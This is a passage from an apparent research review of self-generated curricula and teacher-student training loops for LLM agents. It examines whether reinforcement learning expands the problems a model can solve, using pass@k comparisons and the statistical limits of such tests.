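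The experiments tested two existing methods, OEL and SDPO, in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, and TextCraft, a crafting game. Each cycle had 30 updates. The table gives success rates for OEL without summaries. The ALFWorld results are for its out-of-distribution test, which uses situations unlike those in training.

| Model and test | Before training | Method | Cycle 1 | Cycle 2 | Cycle 3 |
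|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ALFWorld | 39.6 | OEL | 47.1 | 46.1 | 38.5 |
| | | OEL with ReSAIL | 57.3 | 63.5 | 67.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, ALFWorld | 57.0 | OEL | 66.7 | 61.7 | 41.4 |
| | | OEL with ReSAIL | 70.8 | 73.4 | 78.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, TextCraft | 61.3 | OEL | 62.0 | 54.7 | 43.7 |
| | | OEL with ReSAIL | 63.3 | 64.0 | 64.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, TextCraft | 64.0 | OEL | 63.0 | 61.3 | 51.3 |
| | | OEL with ReSAIL | 69.0 | 72.3 | 73.7 |

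All four agents trained with plain OEL ended with lower scores than they had before training. SDPO finished below its first-cycle score in five of the six settings Jin and colleagues tried.

ReSAIL makes two main changes. It trains the student only on the steps where the summary changes the teacher's predictions most (the top 5% in ALFWorld), and gives each selected attempt equal weight. It also adds a retention penalty for changing how the model behaves when it has a summary, because the model will need to use summaries when it becomes the next teacher.

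Selection sped up learning, but the retention penalty prevented the collapse over several cycles. With selection alone, Qwen3-4B scored 61.5% in the ALFWorld test after one cycle, better than with the full method, but only 37.8% after three.

Jin and colleagues looked for the cause by testing the agent with and without a fixed set of summaries. Before training, the summaries raised its success rate from 39.6% to 49.2%. After one cycle with selection but no retention penalty, its success rate was 60.4% without summaries and 61.5% with them. The teacher thus had almost no advantage over its student, as the fading-signal theory predicts. After the third cycle, both rates were about 45%, so the teacher had also become worse.

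With the retention penalty, the third-cycle rates were 67.2% without summaries and 70.3% with them. But penalising changes to the agent's behaviour when it had no summary worked almost as well, with a rate of 65.9% without summaries. Much of the benefit may therefore come from keeping each new model close to the previous one, whether or not the penalty protects its use of summaries.

The differences are large compared with the variation between repeated tests, but Jin and colleagues did not measure variation between training runs. The loop also receives outside information, since the agent collects new attempts in a real simulator each cycle and the summaries account for whether each attempt succeeded. The results are good evidence that a loop can damage its own teacher and that this damage is at least partly avoidable over three cycles.

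### Teachers that supply only tasks

In RST's reinforcement-learning run, DeepSeek-V4-Pro supplied only the tasks. The table compares its scores with those of the student, Qwen3.5-27B.

| Benchmark | Qwen3.5-27B before | After training | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 41.2 | 49.4 | 51.7 | 78% |
| Terminal-Bench Hard | 22.7 | 32.0 | 36.0 | 70% |
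| Long-Horizon Terminal Bench | 18.1 | 22.1 | 30.0 | 33% |

On Terminal-Bench 2, the remaining difference between the student and its task writer is only about as large as the usual variation between test runs. This doesn't show that the student had nearly stopped improving, because a student on its way past its task writer would also reach these scores at some point. Li and colleagues would need to show that the benchmark scores levelled off as training continued, and their results after training don't include that.

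Some students outperform larger models, but those models aren't always their teachers. In *Mock Worlds, Real Skills*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B on about 15,000 invented tool-use tasks, plus 4,000 mathematics and search problems. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, wrote the tool-use tasks. A smaller model simulated the users and tools, and graded each attempt against a list of subgoals and forbidden actions.

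The trained students averaged 42.9 and 46.3 on seven tests of tool use, behind their teacher, Qwen3-235B, at 49.7. Both scored higher than Qwen3-32B, which averaged 36.0 and had no part in their training. On telecom customer service, both students beat the teacher, the 14-billion-parameter one by 44.7 to 37.7 and the smaller one by only half a point.

Lyu and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning with imitation of Qwen3-235B's attempts, using the same amount of data. Imitation gave much smaller gains, which fits the idea that demonstrations limit the student more than the tasks do. The teacher still restricted the tasks somewhat, because the system discarded any task in which the teacher left too many of the planned steps undone.

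That kind of filter can make a curriculum too easy. Ping, Yang and colleagues (2026) designed a system called GRADUS to avoid this. It lists when each action is allowed and what effects it has, then combines these rules into harder tasks. For example, an airline's policy might forbid a customer from cancelling an old, uninsured economy booking after a change of plans, but allow any business-class booking to be cancelled. The agent has to realise that it can upgrade the booking and then cancel it.

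Many of the harder tasks fail at first because either the task or the proposed solution is wrong. GRADUS revises whichever is wrong instead of discarding the task. It accepts a task only when the reference solution and an agent's actions lead to the same result in the real environment. Medium-hard and hard tasks made up 41% of those accepted at first, but 83% of those accepted after the third round of repairs.

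To isolate the effect of the tasks, Ping and colleagues changed only how the teacher produced its tasks and solutions. They kept the teacher (Claude Opus 4.5), the student (Qwen3-8B) and the amount of data the same. The student learned by imitation. The table gives average success on six sets of tasks from τ²-Bench and CAR-Bench, the test for in-car assistants.

| How the teacher produced the training data | Average success |
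|---|---|
| No training | 39% |
| Wrote tasks freely | 45% |
| Built tasks from a graph of related tools | 51% |
| Explored first, then wrote tasks to fit what it had done | 59% |
| Used GRADUS | 76% |
| Opus 4.5 itself | 81% |

With the same teacher, the student closed between 14% and 88% of the gap. A student that stops improving halfway to its teacher's performance may therefore need better tasks rather than a better teacher. The comparison fixes the amount of training data but not the work needed to produce it, and GRADUS probably uses the teacher more for each task.

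Some GRADUS students also outscored the models that wrote their tasks. Qwen3-8B reached 62% with tasks from Qwen3-235B, which scored 58%. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reached 80% by imitating solutions to Opus's tasks and 86% after reinforcement learning, while Opus scored 81%. ClawLoop had already outperformed a pipeline that relied on a stronger teacher, showing that a model can do without one.

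The results on CAR-Bench's hallucination tasks show how this is possible. Opus succeeded on 64% of the tasks in a single attempt and 88% when it could retry with feedback. Imitating successful solutions raised the 30-billion-parameter student from 45% to 74%, above Opus's single-attempt rate. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 91%, slightly above Opus's rate with retries.

These students had trained in the same simulated environments used for the tests, though on different tasks, and Opus had not, so passing Opus there does not make them better agents in general. A stronger teacher still helped: Qwen3-8B reached 76% with tasks from Opus and 62% with tasks from Qwen3-235B. Ping and colleagues did not rebuild the curriculum around the improved students, so their results do not show how far a student could surpass its teacher with further rounds.

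## Whether trained agents can solve what the base model could not

A student that outscores its teacher in single attempts may still solve only tasks that its own base model could solve occasionally. To test this, researchers give the trained model and the base model many attempts at the same tasks and compare pass@k, the share of tasks solved at least once in k attempts, as k grows. If the base model catches up at large k, training mainly made the model more reliable. If the trained model stays ahead or its lead widens, it solves tasks that the base model doesn't solve in the same number of attempts, so training has expanded its capabilities.

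The two curves can also cross. Suppose a base model solves each of ten tasks on 5% of attempts. Its pass@1 is 5%, but with 128 attempts at each task it will almost certainly solve all ten. Training then raises the pass rate to 80% on eight of the tasks and lowers it to zero on the other two. Pass@1 rises to 64%, which makes the model far more useful, but pass@128 falls to 80% because the model can no longer solve two of the tasks.

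### How much the test can show

A base model that fails a task 64 times in a row may still be able to solve it. If its true pass rate is 2%, it will fail all 64 attempts with probability 0.98^64, or about 27%. At 95% confidence, 64 straight failures rule out only pass rates above about 4.6%. Ruling out rates above 1.2% takes 256 failures, and ruling out rates above 0.3% takes 1,024.

No number of failures can show that a base model is strictly unable to solve a problem. Language models give almost every sequence of words some tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts a base model would eventually write any correct answer, as would a program that picked words at random. Researchers should therefore define the boundary of what a base model can solve using a number of attempts that someone could realistically run.

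Luck also affects the comparison between two models. If both have a true pass rate of 2% on each of 100 tasks and make 64 attempts per task, each will solve, on average, about 20 tasks that the other misses. A list of tasks that only the trained model solved is therefore weak evidence unless it is much longer than the list that only the base model solved.

In mathematics, a model can also get the right answer by guessing. Every answer on the AIME is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Programming tasks with thorough tests mostly avoid this problem.

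All-or-nothing scoring can also make gradual progress look sudden. Suppose a task takes 50 steps, the agent has the same chance of getting each step right, and a single mistake fails the whole task.

| Chance of getting each step right | One attempt succeeds | At least one of 64 attempts succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 0.03% | 2% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 28% |
| 95% | 8% | 99% |

Between the first row and the last, the task goes from almost always unsolved to almost always solved within 64 attempts, only because the agent becomes somewhat more reliable at steps it already usually got right. This change can correctly be described as a new ability, if one counts tasks, or as greater reliability, if one counts steps, which probably accounts for some of the disagreement in this field.

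### Mathematics and code

The current dispute largely began with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared trained models with their base models on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The mathematics models were Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion. The trained models were ahead when allowed only a few attempts per problem, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark, typically after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts.

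Yue and colleagues also followed their own training run, in which pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 gradually fell. On the 2024 AIME, almost all the problems that a trained model could solve were ones its base model could also solve.

To check for lucky guesses, the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model to 23. On the AIME, excluding one unclear case, the base model had at least one for five of six problems, and the trained model for four. Results followed the same pattern on programming problems, which are almost impossible to solve by guessing.

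One possible explanation is that training makes a model's attempts too alike. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's sampling temperature (a setting that controls how varied outputs are) until its outputs were as varied as the base model's. The trained model then did slightly better at large k but still trailed the base model, so loss of variety explains only part of the gap. Making 32 attempts per problem during training instead of 8 also helped a little, and the choice among six training algorithms made hardly any difference.

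Training on a stronger model's solutions had the opposite effect. A seven-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, scored well above its base model at every k. This fits the role of demonstrations in the previous section, since a stronger model's solutions can include methods the student would almost never find by itself.

These results are strong evidence about one common kind of training, in which a model answers each of a fixed set of problems in a single response. GRPO gets no training signal from a problem when every attempt at it fails, so it is unsurprising that this training did not expand the range of problems the model could solve. The results are weaker evidence about reinforcement learning in general. Yue and colleagues suggest that larger-scale training, better exploration or interaction with an environment over several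 turns might change the result.

### Longer training and combined skills

*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) reports that prolonged reinforcement learning expands the range of problems a model can solve. Yue and colleagues saw that range narrow, but the two results are compatible if a model first becomes reliable at problems within reach and only later starts to solve harder ones. Longer training can't be the whole explanation, though, because pass@256 was still falling as Yue and colleagues' run went on.

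*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that models learn new skills in reinforcement learning by composing old ones. As a made-up example, suppose a model can reverse a word 90% of the time and can replace each letter with the next one 90% of the time. If it did one after the other, it would complete the combined task 81% of the time. If it succeeds only 1% of the time, it lacks the ability to chain the two operations, and practice on combined tasks could teach it that. Whether the result counts as a new capability depends on the definition. The base model could already do both operations, but it would have been of little use to someone who needed the combined task done.

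Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, combine reinforcement learning with a small amount of outside help. Each of their three rounds has the following steps:

1. The model attempts each training problem up to 256 times, in three separate runs, to find out how many attempts it needs before its first success.
2. It learns from a stronger model's worked solutions to 20 problems. Ten are problems it solves only after more than 32 attempts, and ten are just beyond its reach at 256.
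3. It trains with GRPO on problems in a suitable range of difficulty, which moves upward as the easier ones become reliable.

Across five models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families, average pass@256 was 9.8 points higher than for the base models, while plain reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Two of the three test sets have only 30 problems each, but the average covers all five models, so the result is unlikely to be due to luck alone.

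The outside help is small and targets the problems that give GRPO no signal. But the comparison with plain reinforcement learning doesn't separate the effect of the worked solutions from that of choosing new problems each round. A loop whose model writes its own tasks has no stronger model to provide those solutions, so this is only weak evidence that such a loop could also learn to solve problems its base model could not.

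### Agents that must search twice

An agent's environment can also supply information the model lacks. Suppose an agent must find the nationality of a film's director. If it doesn't already know the answer, it must look up the director, then use the name in a second search. If it's allowed only one search per attempt, making more attempts won't help much.

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) measures PASS@(k,T), the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt can use at most T rounds of interaction. When T is zero, this is ordinary pass@k. Raising k shows how much repeated attempts help, and raising T shows how much further interaction helps.

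The researchers trained two agents from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same 200 questions. One learned by GRPO, which rewarded it for correct answers. The other learned to imitate example searches that the researchers built from the dataset's annotations of which paragraphs contain the evidence. For each question, the agents could search ten paragraphs, two of which were relevant. The table shows how many of the 100 test questions of each kind each agent answered correctly at least once in 64 attempts. The agents could search up to five times per attempt, except in mathematics, where they had no search tool.

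| Test questions | Base model | Reinforcement learning | Imitation | Gained and lost by reinforcement learning against the base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 84 | 84 | 89 | 3 gained, 3 lost |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 86 | 85 | 5 gained, 1 lost |
| Two linked searches | 77 | 81 | 73 | 5 gained, 1 lost |

Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expanded the agent's boundary on linked searches while imitation shrank it. An exact test shows how firmly the counts support this. It uses only the questions on which two agents differ and assumes that, without a real difference, each is equally likely to favour either agent. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 5 to 1 is then

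2 × (1 + 6) / 2^6 ≈ 0.22

so a gap like this would appear by chance more than a fifth of the time. When the two trained agents are compared directly, reinforcement learning solved nine linked questions that imitation missed, and imitation solved one that reinforcement learning missed. The probability is then

2 × (1 + 10) / 2^10 ≈ 0.02

The evidence that reinforcement learning beat imitation is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it went beyond the base model. Imitation gained three questions and lost seven against the base model, a difference that could easily be chance (p of about 0.34). With the independent searches added to the linked ones, reinforcement learning gained 10 questions and lost 2 against the base model (p of about 0.04). That is more encouraging, but combining groups after seeing the results makes evidence look stronger than it is.

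These calculations also don't account for variation between training runs. A checkpoint of the trained agent from 150 steps earlier solved 78 linked questions, one more than the base model. Another run, which added a reward for finding unusual sets of paragraphs and stopped early, also solved 78. It solved four questions that the base model had missed and missed three that the base model had solved.

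The trained agent was slightly worse than the base model in single attempts at linked questions, at 33.5% against 36.3%, and overtook it only at around four attempts. Zhai and colleagues think the agent traded some reliability for a wider range. But its lead with many attempts might also come from more varied searches. It averaged 45.5 different search sequences per question, compared with 40.1 for the base model and 14.7 for the imitating agent. More variety can raise pass@64 without any new skill, and a higher sampling temperature might have raised the base model's score too. The team did not vary the temperature, but calls doing so one of the most important next experiments.

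On each of the five linked questions that only the trained agent solved, the base model found a paragraph with the right name in its first search but then failed to use it. It reworded the first question, made the second search too specific, or picked the wrong name. The trained agent usually copied the name into the next search.

Zhai and colleagues infer that training made the useful strategies in the base model's existing repertoire more likely. This is in some tension with their formal definition of an expanded boundary, which requires the base model to fail no matter how many attempts it gets. A question that the base model would answer once in a few hundred attempts is consistent with both the counts and the proposed mechanism, but solving it would not count as a new capability under that definition.

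### What training over many turns changes

A broader study followed later in 2026. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, trained Qwen3 models with four and eight billion parameters on five kinds of task:

- **FrozenLake.** The agent crosses a grid to reach a goal.
- **DeepCoder-MT.** It submits a program, sees which tests fail and revises the program.
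- **BFCL.** It completes requests by calling software tools.
- **InterCode-SQL.** It writes database queries and can correct them after seeing the results.
- **Terminal-Bench.** It works at a command line.

They used GRPO for the main experiments and repeated the tests with PPO and GiGPO, a method related to GRPO that also gives credit to individual steps. In every case, the trained agents stayed ahead of their base models as the number of attempts, k, grew, up to 128 in the main experiments. The same happened with two models outside the Qwen3 family, one tested on FrozenLake and the other on DeepCoder-MT. Because the result held across tasks and algorithms, it is considerably stronger evidence than Zhai and colleagues' six disputed questions.

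The result still depends on the number of attempts. A trained agent may also take more turns in each attempt, as happened in RST's reinforcement-learning run, and so use more computation. A comparison at equal computation might therefore show a smaller lead.

The lead also depended on how many turns the agent was allowed. The table gives pass@8 for the four-billion-parameter model at a quarter of the usual turn limit and at the full limit. The last column is for BudgetMix, a variant trained with turn limits chosen at random from 10% to 100% of the maximum.

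| Task | Share of the turn limit | Base model | Usual GRPO | GRPO with BudgetMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 25% | 30.3 | 28.7 | 37.6 |
| | 100% | 61.6 | 72.4 | 73.5 |
| DeepCoder-MT | 25% | 34.0 | 29.2 | 38.1 |
| | 100% | 48.3 | 59.0 | 61.2 |
| BFCL | 25% | 3.0 | 2.5 | 8.5 |
| | 100% | 26.4 | 30.2 | 30.8 |
| InterCode-SQL | 25% | 23.1 | 23.1 | 28.9 |
| | 100% | 33.5 | 46.0 | 47.5 |

With the full turn limit, the usual training improved scores on all four tasks. With a quarter of the turns, the trained agent matched the base model or did worse. Some FrozenLake and BFCL tasks can't be solved in so few turns, but both models scored well below the maximum that Zhu and colleagues calculated was possible. BudgetMix raised scores at the short limit without lowering them at the full one, so the weakness seems to come from always training with a generous limit, not from reinforcement learning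 itself.

To find out what the agents had learned, the team put the base model and the trained model in the same situation partway through a task and compared their next actions. They could score single actions exactly on FrozenLake, where a computer can work out the best move, and on DeepCoder-MT, where they counted the tests a program passed. The trained model chose the better action in only 42.8% of FrozenLake situations and 46.8% of DeepCoder-MT situations. During training on DeepCoder-MT, the average reward for whole attempts rose by 0.33, while the average quality of single actions fell by 0.10.

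After a mistake, however, the trained model did better than the base model. Zhu and colleagues inserted bad moves and faulty code, then let both models continue. The trained model chose the better action in about two-thirds of situations. It finished 51.3% of the FrozenLake tasks, compared with 38.6% for the base model, and 38.5% of the programming tasks, compared with 22.9%. For BFCL, they collected 191 failed tool calls from real attempts. The trained model fixed the call on its next action 41.4% of the time, compared with 27.2% for the base model. Its advantage also appeared mainly late in an attempt.

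So the agents mostly learned to recover from errors, which explains why they improved only when they had enough turns. It also explains how pass@k can rise at every k even though single actions get no better, because a base model that usually makes an error somewhere in a long task and rarely recovers will fail nearly every attempt. Learning to recover does not help when the error is an action the agent cannot undo, such as deleting a database.

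Zhu and colleagues also suggest that the base model could produce each step of the trained agent's successful attempts but would almost never produce the whole sequence. On Terminal-Bench, the base model assigned the trained agent's individual actions only somewhat lower probabilities than its own. Over a whole successful attempt, however, the logarithm of the ratio of the trained model's probability to the base model's reached about 228, compared with 26 for the base model's own successful attempts.

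The 50-step example shows why this is plausible for long tasks, but the large ratio is weaker evidence than it seems. On average, any model gives its own outputs a higher probability than another model does, and the differences add up over a long attempt. Length alone doesn't explain the gap, because most of it remained when attempts were matched by length. But the ratio also compares the probability of one exact wording, including the reasoning, and a successful attempt could be written in countless other ways. The ratio does show that training changed the agent's behaviour a great deal. The pass@k curves are better evidence that the base model seldom finds any successful route.

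### An agent trained on questions it wrote

Most of these experiments use a fixed set of tasks, so they can show that reinforcement learning changes which tasks an agent can solve, but not that self-written tasks help. *KARL* (2026), from the software company Databricks, comes closer to a self-generated curriculum. Its agent answers questions by searching large collections of documents, and in each round the current model writes the questions for its own training. It explores the documents, proposes a question and an answer based on what it found, then attempts the question eight times. A filter discards questions that it gets right every time or never, and a separate model removes those that are ambiguous or whose proposed answers are wrong.

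One version trained for three rounds on writing reports from biomedical research, and its score rose from 66.0 to 85.0 without levelling off. After the third round, the best of its two attempts scored higher on average than the best of sixteen by the base model, GLM 4.5 Air. If training had only made good reports more common, sixteen attempts should have been enough for the base model to catch up.

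This measure differs from pass@k because a report earns partial credit for each expected point it covers. The average best score can rise because the agent has learned to include a few more points in every report. That is a real improvement, but it doesn't mean the agent can answer questions it previously could not. The test also has only 65 questions. Some of them served as examples when the agent wrote its practice questions, and although the team removed close copies, the practice was still very similar to the test.

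A second version, trained on questions with a single right answer, gives more direct evidence. The team sorted practice questions by how often the base model solved them in 16 attempts, then tested the agent on them after one round of training. Of the questions the base model had never solved, the trained model solved 37.2% at least once. It also solved, at least once, every question the base model had always solved. The training had excluded both groups, so the agent had not simply memorised the answers.

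Some of that 37.2% would probably have appeared without any training. A model that solves a question 5% of the time has a 44% chance of failing all 16 attempts, and would then have a 56% chance of succeeding at least once in another 16. Running the untrained model again on the questions it failed would show how many it solves by chance, and the same check would help with every claim that training let a model solve questions it previously could not.

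The results also don't show whether the questions had to change between rounds. To test that, the team would have needed to train another agent on the first round's questions for the same number of rounds.

### Stepping stones to unsolved problems

Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, did compare self-written practice with direct training. They started with mathematics problems that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had failed 128 times out of 128, and used half for training and half for testing. Their system, SOAR, starts with the proposer and the solver as copies of this model, and repeats these steps:

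1. The proposer writes several sets of 64 questions with answers. It never sees the hard problems.
2. For each set, a copy of the solver trains on the questions for ten updates.
3. The proposer's reward for the set is the change in that solver's accuracy on a sample of the hard training problems.
4. The solver normally goes back to where it started. When recent rewards average more than one percentage point, the best of the improved solvers becomes the new starting point.

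Most of the loops described so far reward the proposer for writing tasks of moderate difficulty. SOAR instead rewards it for writing questions that help the solver with other problems. A model that can't solve a hard calculus problem might still be able to write simple exercises on the rule the problem requires.

The table gives approximate pass@32 on the held-out problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems.

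| Training | Pass@32 |
|---|---|
| Hard problems only | 9.6% |
| Hard problems only, with four times as many attempts at each | 12.4% |
| The solver that improved during the loop | 18.1% |
| A new solver trained on the loop's best questions, then on the hard problems | 18.9% |

The questions themselves were useful, because they also helped a new solver that had not taken part in the loop. They produced about three-quarters of the improvement that came from adding 6,750 human-written problems to the hard ones. Questions that the proposer developed for MATH also raised pass@32 by about six points on a separate collection of olympiad problems. On HARP, another set of competition problems, the loop gained 4.2 points over direct training.

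When a stronger model checked the useful questions, it found that only about a third had a fully correct answer, though 63% made mathematical sense. This seems to conflict with the harm from wrong labels in other loops. But SOAR's solver trained on only a few hundred such questions, and the hard problems it trained on next had correct answers, so it had less time to learn mistakes. The effect of random rewards on Qwen models is unlikely to explain the gains, because this solver is a Llama model.

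Sundaram and colleagues also trained proposers with the usual reward for moderate difficulty. These proposers' questions were correct more often, at 55%, but were far less varied and helped the solver less on both MATH and HARP. Solvers trained on questions from one of the three proposers made little or no progress on the hard problems. Measuring the proposer's effect on real problems seems to protect against some of the drift seen in earlier loops, much as the list of unsolved theorems did in the Lean run.

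It is less clear how much the loop expanded the range of problems the model can solve. The base model solved some of the supposedly unsolvable problems when the researchers sampled it again. This is expected, because a model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail all 128 attempts about 28% of the time. The final test also stops at 32 attempts, fewer than the 128 used to choose the problems. If every problem's pass rate had risen from 0.3% to 0.7%, pass@32 would have gone from about 9% to 20%, close to the change in the table. An increase that small could help training a great deal, since it gives GRPO-like methods more successes to learn from, but it would not show that the solver could do anything the base model never could.

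The comparison also favours SOAR because its loop used more computation than even the run with four times as many attempts. Finding the questions took up to 200 rounds of proposer training, and every round trained several solvers. Sundaram and colleagues name this heavy use of computation as the method's main limitation. The comparison is therefore good evidence that a small model can write practice questions that help it learn when it is stuck, but it does not show that writing them was a better use of computation than making many more direct attempts.

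### The missing comparison

None of these experiments shows whether self-written tasks expand what a model can solve more than fixed tasks would. *KARL*'s agent wrote its own questions, but the team had no matching run on fixed questions and compared at most 16 attempts. SOAR included a run on fixed problems, but that run used less computation, and the test allowed only 32 attempts. The seven-billion-parameter Lean prover solved more problems than plain reinforcement learning did, but it was training on those problems, and the count included proofs from the whole run instead of only the finished model's.

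A direct test would start two training runs from the same base model. One would use a fixed set of tasks, and the other would use the same set as seeds for generating new tasks each round. Both would get the same total computation, including whatever the second run used to generate tasks, check them and train the proposer. The researchers would then give the base model and both trained models at least 256 attempts at tasks that appeared in neither run, with the same limit on turns and the best sampling temperature for each model.

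Researchers would also need to count the tasks each model gained and lost, since an average could hide equal gains and losses. They would need to sample the base model twice to measure how much its results vary by chance, and repeat both training runs. If the loop's lead over the fixed-task run disappeared by 256 attempts, the self-written tasks would mainly have made the solver more reliable. If the lead remained or grew, and the base model did not catch up either, the self-written tasks would have enabled the solver to solve problems it could not have solved without them using the same computation.
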